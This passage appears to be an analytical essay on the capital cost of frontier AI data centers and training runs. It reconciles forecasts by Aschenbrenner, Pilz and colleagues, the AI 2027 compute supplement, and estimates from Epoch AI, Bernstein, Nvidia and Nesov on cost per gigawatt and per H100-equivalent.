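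Power has followed a similar path. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026 is about 1.2 GW with cooling and other losses, more than the 1 GW that Pilz and colleagues forecast for June 2027. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest in Epoch AI's list of plans, would have 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total, compared with the 2 GW that Pilz and colleagues forecast for June 2028. None of the planned sites comes near their 5 GW forecast for June 2029.

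### What a seven-month doubling implies for cost

Cost grows more slowly than computing capacity, which grows 3.3 times a year, because speed per dollar also improves. If speed per dollar rises 1.36 times a year, as Pilz and colleagues measured, cost grows 2.4 times a year. If it rises 45% a year, as Epoch AI measured for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, cost grows 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI's page *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is also 2.3 times a year. Cost grows at that rate too if the cost per gigawatt stays the same.

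The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since Epoch AI derives the computing capacity of most sites from their power. The growth rate of the record is also very uncertain. Dividing its range of 2.3 to 5.1 by 1.45 implies that cost grows by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5 a year.

If hardware cost grew 2.3 times a year, it would rise from $7 billion in March 2025 to about $550 billion in June 2030. The trillion-dollar cluster would need slightly faster growth, 2.57 times a year, for the whole period. But the 2.3 rate covers about two years in which companies opened their first gigawatt-scale sites, and the average must also include the pause before late 2027.

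An estimate based on the Wisconsin site includes the pause. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site would cost about $86 billion. Colossus cost about $10 billion in March 2025, with $3 billion for the facility. The implied growth in cost from Colossus to the Wisconsin site is just under 2 times a year, close to the 1.9 that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which puts the annual multiplier between about 1.8 and 2.2. A larger site could still open by then, but with a two-year construction time its owner would have had to start by mid-2026.

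If cost kept growing at just under 2 times a year after 2028, the largest site in June 2030 would cost about $350 billion, including buildings. The comparable figure from Pilz and colleagues' forecast is $290 billion.

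## AI 2027: a trillion dollars a year worldwide, $100 billion for one company

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* reaches a trillion dollars in 2027, three years earlier than Aschenbrenner's table, but that figure is a year of worldwide spending on new AI data centers. He put the leading AI company's computing bill that year at about $100 billion. The forecast doesn't price individual clusters, but it gives a price per H100e for every year from 2023 to 2027 and the number of H100e used for each training run it lists, which is enough to work out what its largest cluster would cost.

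*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, mostly inside a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose models are named Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. Dean considered his worldwide figures fairly independent of this story. His figures for OpenBrain's spending depend on it much more, because he assumed that the company would move its chips toward automated research.

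### 60 million H100e at $15,000 each

Dean estimated production by multiplying the total area of the AI chips made each year by their speed per unit of area. For 2027, 25 million H100-sized chips with 2.4 times the H100's speed per area make 60 million H100 equivalents (H100e). He expected chip production to grow about 1.65 times a year. He based that rate on two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory, which is the fast memory beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. He thought capacity for both would double each year, but reduced the growth rate by a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

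He called his price per H100e the "total cost of ownership", a term that usually includes electricity and upkeep. His notes define it more narrowly, as computing hardware with servers and networking but without cooling, power supply or links across the campus. It is therefore a capital cost for IT hardware. His spending figures also include the data centers, so subtracting the hardware shows how much he left for facilities:

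| Year | H100e produced | Price per H100e | Hardware | Total spending | Left for facilities | Power added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | $50,000 | $100 billion | $110 billion | $10 billion | not given |
| 2024 | 5 million | $40,000 | $200 billion | $270 billion | $70 billion | 4 GW |
| 2025 | 11 million | $25,000 | $275 billion | $400 billion | $125 billion | 6 GW |
| 2026 | 25 million | $20,000 | $500 billion | $600 billion | $100 billion | 14 GW |
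| 2027 | 60 million | $15,000 | $900 billion | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 33 GW |

The last row leaves about $3 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. At the $10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues assume, 33 GW of facilities would cost $330 billion, bringing the 2027 total to $1.23 trillion. For hardware and these facilities to fit within $1 trillion, the hardware would have to cost about $11,000 per H100e.

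Builders pay for much of a site before the chips arrive, so some of the cost of the 2027 facilities would fall in the 2026 budget. But that budget also has only $100 billion left for facilities. From 2024 to 2027, the forecast leaves $395 billion for 57 GW, or about $7 billion per gigawatt, so the shortfall is mild over the whole period but severe at the end. The trillion is best read as the price of the hardware plus a token sum for buildings.

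### How the price falls from $50,000 to $15,000

The price line falls by a factor of 3.3 in four years, which means that computing speed per dollar improves by about 35% a year. The decline is uneven because buyers move from one generation of chips to the next. Another table in the forecast gives hardware costs for individual chips, again without the data center:

| Chip | Main period of use | Hardware cost | H100e per chip | Cost per H100e |
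|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2023–2024 | $40,000 | 1 | $40,000 |
| B200 | 2025–2026 | $50,000 | 2.5 | $20,000 |
| R200 Ultra | 2027 | $100,000 | about 6 | about $17,000 |
| OpenBrain's own inference chip | 2027 | $600,000 | 100 | $6,000 |

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the R200 to its successor, Rubin. The R200 Ultra's speed of six H100e is the figure Dean gave for Rubin chips in general. OpenBrain's own chip is cheap per H100e because no chip designer takes a profit on it. Dean put the chip's manufacturing cost at around $400,000, most of it for memory. The 2027 price of $15,000 is the average buyers would pay if about a sixth of the H100e came from such in-house chips and the rest from Rubin.

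The rate of improvement in speed per dollar comes from comparing successive chips. Measured by rental prices, speed per dollar doubled in the 16 months between the A100 and the H100. The B200 was expected to cost 1.3 times as much as the H100 and run 2.5 times as fast, which would raise speed per dollar 1.9 times in about 20 months, or 1.5 times a year. Dean expected that rate to continue through 2026 and then drop to 1.2 times in 2027, because competition for scarce chips would raise prices. The average over the three years is about 1.4 times a year.

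His price line does not fully follow this reasoning. The fall from $20,000 to $15,000 per H100e in 2027 is a 1.33-fold gain. With a 1.2-fold gain, the price would be $16,700, and 60 million H100e would cost $1 trillion, excluding buildings.

The price line is also a little higher than his own estimates of what the largest buyers spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI paid $36,000 to $39,000 per H100e, while Google, which designs its own chips, paid $22,000. The five averaged about $33,000, compared with $40,000 on the line. For 2025 he projected an average of about $22,000 for the same companies, compared with $25,000 on the line. They bought most of the world's supply in that projection, so the other buyers would have had to pay about $48,000 per H100e to bring the average up to the line. Part of the gap may be rounding, and smaller customers do pay more.

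### One company's $100 billion

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5 times, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to about 20% at the end of 2027. Together these make the company's computing power grow 3.4 times a year. Better chips absorb part of the cost:

Growth in spending = growth in compute / growth in speed per dollar = 3.4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.4 times a year

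In the text he divides by 1.5, which would give 2.3, not his 2.4. Spending that starts at $6 billion in 2024 reaches $86 billion in 2027 if it grows by a factor of 3.4 / 1.4 each year, and $70 billion if the factor is 3.4 / 1.5. His table reaches $100 billion because spending in it grows by a factor of at least 2.5 every year.

This $100 billion is the cost of using computing power for a year, and OpenBrain would rent much of that computing power. Buying the machines would cost far more. At the end of 2027 the company uses 15 to 20 million H100e and about 10 GW. At $15,000 per H100e, the hardware alone would cost $225 billion to $300 billion, and at $10 billion per gigawatt, the facilities would add about $100 billion. Pilz and colleagues forecast a single machine with as much computing power as 20 million H100e in June 2030, but OpenBrain's chips are spread over many sites and used for many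 purposes.

The forecast gives the company's yearly spending in two places, and the two series disagree. One accompanies the average number of H100e in use and splits 2027 into quarters of $20 billion, $25 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion, which add up to $120 billion. The other is an annual cost line that ends at $100 billion. Dividing each by the H100e-hours in the year gives an implied price for one hour of one H100e:

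| Year | Average H100e in use | Spending, usage table | Per H100e-hour | Spending, annual cost line | Per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | $5.4 billion | $2.47 | $6 billion | $2.74 |
| 2025 | 1 million | $12.5 billion | $1.43 | $16 billion | $1.83 |
| 2026 | 4 million | $30 billion | $0.86 | $40 billion | $1.14 |
| 2027 | 10.75 million | $120 billion | $1.27 | $100 billion | $1.06 |

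In the usage table, the hourly price falls by almost two-thirds up to 2026, then rises by half in 2027. Scarce chips could cause a rise, but Dean still expected speed per dollar to improve that year. If it improved by a factor of 1.2 from 2026, the 2027 bill would be $67 billion. The annual cost line falls every year, and its small decline in 2027 fits his expectation of a tighter market much better than the usage table's increase does.

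The $0.86 for 2026 is also hard to reconcile with his hardware prices. The average H100e in use that year would have cost about $24,000, which is $0.68 an hour over the four years he assumed chips stay usable. Electricity and the building add roughly $0.16, so a cloud company renting out its chips would make almost no profit at $0.86 and a reasonable profit at $1.14.

### What the inconsistencies change

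The difference between $100 billion and $120 billion is small for a forecast of this kind. It matters only when calculating the cost per chip, because the two series then move in opposite directions in 2027. In one passage, Dean gives the growth in the company's share as 1.4 times a year instead of 1.5, which would reduce both its computing power and its bill in 2027 by about a fifth.

He also used two values for compute utilization. The company's yearly FLOP budget assumes 30%, while the caption of a chart on computing growth assumes 40%. The choice doesn't affect the price of a chip or OpenBrain's spending, but 40% utilization gives a third more FLOP for the same money, which makes a run of fixed size a quarter cheaper.

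His notes on OpenAI's training in 2024 give 35% for pre-training (the initial training on text) and 20% for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. He expected post-training to take 60% of training compute in 2026 and 95% by late 2027. The average weighted by those shares is about 26% in 2026 and 21% at the end of 2027, well below the 30% in his budget. At 21%, his last training runs would cost about 50% more per FLOP than the forecast implies.

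The missing facility spending affects the headline figure most, adding about $230 billion to the trillion, more than the leading company's entire bill.

### Pricing the Agent-2 run

Agent-2 is the largest single training run in the forecast, at 2 × 10^28 FLOP between April 2026 and March 2027. Dean counted FLOP with 16-bit numbers, and the same run with 8-bit numbers would perform 4 × 10^28. He did not price it, but he gave the shares from which he calculated it. The world has an average of 38 million H100e in that period, OpenBrain uses 14% of them, and the run takes 36% of OpenBrain's share:

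38 million × 0.14 × 0.36 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Running for a year at 16-bit speed, these could perform 6 × 10^28 FLOP at their peak, so the run achieves 33% of it.

Applying the same 36% to the company's spending over those twelve months gives an estimate of Agent-2's cost. The spending comes to $42.5 billion, which is $22.5 billion for the last three quarters of 2026 (three-quarters of that year's $30 billion) plus $20 billion for the first quarter of 2027, and 36% of it is about $15 billion. The annual cost line gives about $17 billion if the first quarter's share of 2027 is the same as in the usage table. Agent-2 would thus cost around $16 billion, roughly 40 times the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5.

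The hourly prices from the usage table give a cost for the other runs too:

| Model | Training period | H100e in the run | FLOP (16-bit) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 240,000 | 1 × 10^27 | $2.5 billion |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 650,000 | 4 × 10^27 | $5 billion |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 1.9 million | 2 × 10^28 | $16 billion |
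| Agent-3 | to August 2027 | 2.3 million | another 1 × 10^28 | $10 billion |
| Agent-4 | to December 2027 | 2.9 million | another 1 × 10^28 | $11 billion |

Agent-2 costs about as much as the $16 billion in hardware depreciation that Epoch AI's 2030 run would incur, although the 2030 run performs five times as many FLOP at 8-bit precision. The later run uses cheaper chips, and its $16 billion excludes electricity, buildings and a cloud company's profit.

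A cluster of 1.9 million H100e would cost $38 billion in hardware at the 2026 price of $20,000 each. At 700 watts per H100e, it would need 1.3 GW, so a facility at $10 billion per gigawatt would add $13 billion. The total of about $50 billion is within Aschenbrenner's "tens of billions" for 2026, though his cluster has only a million H100e. Dean thought developers might spread their largest runs over two or three data centers, in which case no single site would cost that much.

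The 36% is the weakest number in this calculation. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024, while the scenario assigns more than a third of all the company's computing to one model. If a tenth of OpenBrain's computing bill went to the final run, Agent-2 would cost about $4 billion. The rest would pay for experiments, failed attempts and smaller models, which the scenario partly counts as training.

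### Prices since the forecast

Dean's hardware prices for 2025 and 2026 have held up well. His 2025 price is $25,000 per H100e. Epoch AI puts the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems at $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e, which becomes $23,000 to $29,000 after adding the server and network shares from the 100,000-H100 example. His 2026 price is $20,000. The Colossus 2 site cost an estimated $32,200 per H100e including buildings, or about $22,000 for hardware alone if hardware is 69% of the total, as at Abilene. Epoch AI's site costs are rougher than its chip prices, though.

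His price halved between 2023 and 2025, which means speed per dollar improved by 41% a year, close to the 45% that Epoch AI measured.

Worldwide averages hide large differences between suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists the Huawei Horinger site in China at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e, or $79,000 each including the building. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so a site with the same computing power needs far more electrical capacity, which raises the cost under Epoch AI's method.

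Chip rental prices have not followed purchase prices. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much computing power. Dean expected competition for chips to raise prices, but only in 2027.

Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, the same amount as the forecast's annual cost line gives for OpenBrain. It estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 400,000 H100e to 1.7 million over the year, close to the 1.6 million OpenBrain has at about the same time (9% of 18 million). OpenAI's capacity must have averaged around a million H100e in 2025, so it paid roughly $1.75 to $2 per H100e-hour. This supports the annual cost line's $1.83 over the usage table's $1.43, though Epoch AI calls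 its capacity estimates more tentative than its usual data.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, a quarter more than the $40 billion in the annual cost line. If OpenAI's capacity quadruples again, as Epoch AI thinks likely for the leading companies, it will average about 4 million H100e over the year, the same as OpenBrain's. OpenAI would then be paying about $1.43 per H100e-hour, a quarter more than the price from the annual cost line and two-thirds more than the price from the usage table. At $1.43, Agent-2 would cost $24 billion.

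Individual contracts can be much more expensive. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year to lease Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, that is $5.70 per H100e-hour. The price would fall to $2 only if the deal included well over half a million H100e at Colossus 2, about half of that site. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

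The stock of chips has also grown roughly as forecast. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in January. By May, Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were running at the end of 2025.

### What the AI Futures Project has revised

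In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that compute growth was "mostly on pace", while progress across all the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute.

The likely exception was the largest training run. The group's best guess, with very wide uncertainty, was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5. By then the scenario had OpenBrain finishing Agent-1 at a cost of about $5 billion, and no published estimate for a real run comes near that. The forecast has therefore been much more accurate about the cost of computing power than about how much of it goes into one model.

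The AI Futures Project now expects growth in training compute to slow. *Europe 2031*, a separate scenario whose compute forecast draws heavily on Dean's, reports that the group's 2025 projection reached 435 GW of AI data centers worldwide by 2030. *Europe 2031* itself projects about 370 GW by 2031 and says this is in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. The main reason for the slowdown is a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Dean had already expected growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25 times a year after 2027.

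This revision keeps the price per gigawatt the same but adds gigawatts more slowly, which greatly reduces the yearly totals. At Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, going from 62 GW at the end of 2027 to 435 GW three years later would cost about $11 trillion, or nearly $4 trillion a year. The slower path adds about 340 GW between the start of 2026 and 2031, which would cost $1.7 trillion to $2 trillion a year.

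*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, has its own compute supplement. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, including delaying superintelligence until 2040, so its path for computing power is a recommendation, not an update of the 2027 forecast.

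## What a gigawatt costs to build at 2025–2026 prices

Published estimates of the cost of one gigawatt of AI data center in 2025 and 2026 range from about $30 billion to $60 billion. They differ partly because they use different definitions of a gigawatt and partly because they assume different chips. All are far above the $10 billion per gigawatt implied by Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster.

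### Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, puts the capital cost of the whole site at $31.2 billion. Each of the site's eight buildings costs $3.9 billion and has about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and 103 MW of IT power. Together they have 1.02 million H100e and 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.15 GW with cooling and other losses. That is $30,600 per H100e, including the buildings.

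The power figure is well supported. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 MW. That is 103 MW each, which matches the figure the developer Crusoe gave earlier. OpenAI's capacity at the site will probably not grow much further, because Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had pulled out of a planned expansion.

The cost is less certain, since Epoch AI calculates it from the power and Oracle has not published a figure. TechSpot reported that Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for the site, and that Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital raised $15 billion for construction. The total of about $55 billion is three-quarters more than Epoch AI's estimate.

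Most of the gap is in the hardware. For 400,000 chips, $40 billion comes to $100,000 per chip, while Epoch AI estimates about $54,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network. Oracle's commitment may therefore cover more than one set of chips for the eight buildings.

The $15 billion for construction is easier to believe. It equals $18 million per megawatt of IT power, and Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports an average of $17.6 million per megawatt for new sites in the United States and Canada, excluding chips. That average comes from Cushman & Wakefield, which also found that construction costs per megawatt had risen 21% since late 2024. Epoch AI's allowance of about $12 million per megawatt may be too low. Using the $15 billion instead would raise the cost of the Abilene site to about $37 billion, or $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

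Exame also describes a Bloomberg scenario in which a 1 GW site near Abilene costs $30 billion. That includes $17.1 billion for chips and servers, $3 billion for electrical equipment, $1.7 billion for cooling and a $2.8 billion reserve for overruns. Bloomberg used the upper end of its estimates, but its total is still the lowest any of these analysts gives for a gigawatt.

Some press figures leave out most of the hardware. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* gives $7.3 billion as the reported cost of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and $24.1 billion as Epoch AI's estimate. The $7.3 billion probably covers the buildings and their equipment but not the chips, because it is 30% of Epoch AI's estimate, almost exactly the share of Abilene's cost that Epoch AI assigns to the facility.

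### Bernstein's $35 billion, rack by rack

Bernstein, an investment research firm, started from the cost of one rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips that work closely together. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein put this at $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million was computing hardware and $2.5 million was the rack's share of the physical site. A gigawatt costing $35 billion would therefore hold about 5,900 racks.

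| Part of the site | Share of cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Ordinary processors | 3% | $1.1 billion |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4–0.5 billion |
| Electrical and mechanical systems | nearly a third | about $11 billion |
| Building, land and the rest | about an eighth | about $4 billion |

The chips come to about $32,000 each, near the bottom of the $33,000 to $42,000 that Epoch AI gives for the same product.

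Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of the total cost, or $10 billion per gigawatt. A company that designs its own chips avoids part of this, but Bernstein thought it would save only about 19% overall, because the firms that help design the chips also take a profit and the rest of the site costs the same. That would bring a gigawatt down to about $28 billion.

Bernstein found its own figure consistent with statements from the chip companies Broadcom and AMD, which cite $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Those sums are the revenue a chip supplier could hope to earn from each gigawatt. They exclude the building, so they should be well below the cost of the site.

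### Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion

Nvidia's own figures are higher. The Bernstein article traces the range of $50 billion to $60 billion to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which took place on 27 August 2025. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, repeated or changed it several times over the following year:

| Date | Cost of one gigawatt, according to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | $50 billion to $60 billion |
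| June 2026 | $50 billion to $60 billion, and soon $80 billion to $100 billion |
| August 2026 | $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier |
| October 2026 | $50 billion |

El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026) reported the June figures from a speech in Taipei. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reported that Huang said in October that his $50 billion included land, power, the building, computing equipment, networking, storage and cooling. He did not explain why this figure was $10 billion lower than in August. These are round numbers given to an audience, so a $10 billion difference between two of them means little.

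Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) gives more precise figures for the company's potential sales per gigawatt: $18 billion for the H100's generation, $25 billion for Blackwell, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in volume in August 2026. These figures assume that a customer buys everything Nvidia offers, including networking and ordinary processors.

Blackwell was the current product in August 2025, and $25 billion of Nvidia equipment is hard to reconcile with a total of $50 billion or $60 billion for the site. The rest of the site would have to cost $25 billion to $35 billion, about twice what Bernstein allowed for the facility. Bernstein explained that Nvidia was "looking ahead to future GPU cycles", and the Vera Rubin figures support this.

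### Vera Rubin and the price of memory

Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems would cost $47 billion. According to 許's account in the Taiwanese press, *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*, the site's 3,557 racks would cost $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total. Land, buildings, substations and cooling would cost another $15 billion. The total is $12 billion higher than Bernstein's Blackwell estimate, and almost all of the increase is in the racks, since the allowance for the facility is nearly the same.

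Several outlets, including Digital Citizen in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, credit the $47 billion to Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of the racks. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* shows that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, was giving an example. His example has the same 3,557 racks, $9.1 million per rack and electricity bill as Bernstein's note. The two figures are almost certainly one estimate, so they do not confirm each other.

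Morgan Stanley had earlier put the rack at $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the last Blackwell version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The headline's 485% seems to be a mistake, since the article itself and PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* both give a 435% increase in memory cost, to $2 million per rack. Memory would therefore add about $1.6 million per rack, or nearly $6 billion per gigawatt, out of a total increase of $3.8 million per rack.

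The 2026 memory shortage explains only part of this. A Vera Rubin rack also contains three times as much ordinary memory as the first Blackwell racks, plus about $1 million of flash storage, of which those racks had very little. Bernstein's estimate for a rack is higher than Morgan Stanley's mainly because Bernstein expected the price of high-bandwidth memory to rise further. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports that Bernstein expected the price to triple to $53 per gigabyte in 2027, and Nvidia to pass the cost on. With Morgan Stanley's rack price, Bernstein's estimate for a gigawatt would be about $43 billion.

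Nvidia has not yet passed on all of its higher costs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the company was absorbing them in late 2026 to honor existing orders, and that its gross margin would fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. New prices will apply in its next fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. If costs stopped rising, a price increase of about 4% would raise its margin to the 72% to 73% that Nvidia expects for that year. But Nvidia said in August that memory prices would rise further, so the cost of a gigawatt is more likely to rise than fall in 2027.

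### Three ways to count a gigawatt

The estimates for Blackwell nearly agree once they refer to the same kind of power. By Epoch AI's figures, the 72 chips in a rack at Abilene need about 148 kW of IT power. Epoch's ratio of IT power to server power is 1.14, so the servers alone need about 130 kW. Bernstein's 5,900 racks per gigawatt allow 169 kW each, or 1.3 times the server power, so its gigawatt must include cooling and losses. The same is true of its Vera Rubin estimate, in which the racks draw 220 kW each, or 783 MW in total, and the other 217 MW must go to other equipment.

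| Estimate | Per gigawatt of server power | Per gigawatt of IT power | Per gigawatt of site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, mostly Blackwell | $44 billion | $38 billion | about $30 billion |
| Bernstein, Blackwell | $45 billion | $40 billion | $35 billion |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin | $60 billion | $53 billion | $47 billion |

Nvidia does not define its gigawatt, but its figures fit best if it counts only server power. On that basis, Bernstein's estimates put racks at $26 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $41 billion for Vera Rubin, close to Nvidia's $25 billion and $40 billion. The full cost of a Vera Rubin site on the same basis also matches Huang's $60 billion. His figure and Bernstein's $47 billion therefore seem to describe the same site, with Huang dividing its cost by rack power and Bernstein by total site power.

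Power plants are a small part of the cost. Generators and turbines make up about 6% of Bernstein's total, or $2 billion per gigawatt, and Aschenbrenner priced a whole gas-fired plant at under $1 billion per gigawatt. Even if the turbine shortage had tripled that price, the increase would add less than a tenth to the cost of a Blackwell site.

The cluster's owner may also have another company supply the power plant. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI used turbines from the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure. It also reports that a joint venture, 50.1% owned by Solaris and the rest by xAI, was to own about 900 MW of turbines for Colossus 2. Renting turbines lowers the cluster's capital cost and raises its running cost.

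### Dearer gigawatts, cheaper computation

Between Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the cost of a gigawatt rose by a third while the cost of an H100e fell by a third. Both are possible because the newer chips perform more operations per watt:

Cost per H100e = cost per gigawatt / H100e per gigawatt

A Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, so a rack of 72 counts as 180. Bernstein puts a Vera Rubin rack at 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell rack, or about 630 H100e.

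| | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Racks per gigawatt of site power | 5,900 | 3,557 |
| H100e per rack | 180 | 630 |
| H100e per gigawatt | 1.07 million | 2.24 million |
| Cost per gigawatt | $35 billion | $47 billion |
| Cost per H100e | $32,800 | $21,000 |

A gigawatt of Vera Rubin has 2.1 times the computing speed of a gigawatt of Blackwell and costs 1.34 times as much. At $73 billion, it would cost as much per H100e as Blackwell. If the cost of a gigawatt reaches the $80 billion to $100 billion that Huang forecast, each gigawatt will have to hold 3.8 million to 4.8 million H100e to match Vera Rubin's cost per H100e.

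Bernstein puts the price of a Vera Rubin rack at $9.1 million, nearly 170% more than its $3.4 million figure for a Blackwell rack. The Taiwanese account of Bernstein's note mistakenly gives the increase over the previous rack as 14%, which is the difference between Bernstein's $9.1 million and the $8 million that other analysts commonly quoted for the same Vera Rubin rack.

The fall in cost per H100e is a 1.56-fold gain in speed per dollar, but the annual rate depends on the dates used. Oracle received its first Blackwell racks at Abilene in June 2025, and Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin 14 months later, which would make the gain 46% a year. But Bernstein expects customers to install Vera Rubin in large numbers only in 2027. Over two years, the gain is 25% a year, less than the 35% that Aschenbrenner assumed.

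### Nesov's 5 GW training system

Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of AI computing on an internet forum, priced a training system for 2028 at about $200 billion. He began with the largest systems of earlier years, counting the power of the whole site:

| Year | Chips | Site power | Peak 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 22 MW | 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 150 MW | 10^20 FLOP/s |
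| 2026 | 400,000 Blackwell chips | 900 MW | 10^21 FLOP/s |

Power grew about sixfold every two years, and speed about twelvefold. Two more years of growth at these rates would produce a 5 GW system in 2028 with about 160 times the speed of the 2024 system, or 16 million H100e.

He put the computing hardware for 5 GW at $140 billion, or $28 billion per gigawatt, which is between Bernstein's $20 billion for Blackwell and $32 billion for Vera Rubin. For the facility, he started from the $15 billion raised for Abilene. If the cost grew in proportion to power, 5 GW would cost about $70 billion. If it grew in proportion to floor area, 5 GW would cost only $30 billion. He expected racks in 2028 to draw 600 kW each, so a 5 GW site would need only about twice the space of a 1 GW site in 2026. He settled on $60 billion for the facility.

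Nesov's total is $40 billion per gigawatt, or $12,500 per H100e. The New Mexico site planned for the same year comes to about $11,800 per H100e, so his price is reasonable by that standard. At Bernstein's price for Vera Rubin, 5 GW would cost $235 billion.

Nesov did not think anyone would build such a system by the end of 2028. OpenAI's announced projects covered about 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years, and he treated this as a soft upper limit because it depended on the company's growth. The power was also spread over several sites, and much of it would go to running finished models and smaller experiments. He argued that a developer planning a much larger training run would build larger single sites to keep that option available. He expected the largest training systems of 2027 and 2028 to use about 2 GW.

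The plans that Epoch AI tracks for 2028 fit his view, with 1.75 GW of IT power in New Mexico and 2.26 GW in Wisconsin, but a newer project does not. In August 2026, Nvidia announced an initial 4.25 GW for OpenAI at one campus in Portsmouth, Ohio, with about 1.5 million of its chips in each generation of equipment. If they were Rubin chips, the site would have about 13 million H100e, more than twice as many as the New Mexico site and not far from Nesov's 16 million. At $47 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $200 billion.

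The campus weakens his argument that no developer plans single sites of this size, but his date could still be right. Epoch AI found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to their first gigawatt, and this one needs more than four years.

A delay would change the price per H100e more than the total cost. Nesov expected that if the 5 GW system opened in 2030 instead, the next generation of chips would double its computing speed at about the same cost, giving it 32 million H100e at $6,250 each. The step from Blackwell to Vera Rubin suggests that he was right about the speed but too optimistic about the cost. If the cost per gigawatt again rose by a third, the system would cost about $270 billion, or $8,400 per H100e.

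### Repricing the projections

Dean's assumed 2027 hardware price of $15,000 per H100e holds up well against the $14,400 per H100e that Bernstein gives for a Vera Rubin rack. If all 60 million H100e in his forecast were Vera Rubin systems, they would cost about $1.26 trillion with their buildings. That is about a quarter-trillion dollars more than he forecast, because he mostly omits facility spending.

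The 2030 system that Pilz and colleagues forecast would have 20 million H100e and need 9 GW. Vera Rubin systems could already fit that many H100e into 9 GW, but they would cost about $420 billion, compared with $290 billion for the forecast system and its facility. The forecast does not look too low, because chips will improve for three more years before 2030.

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster is much further from current prices:

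| Cost per gigawatt | Basis | 100 GW costs | $1 trillion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Aschenbrenner's 2030 row | $1 trillion | 100 GW |
| $27 billion | Nesov, from a $4 billion cluster of 150 MW | $2.7 trillion | 37 GW |
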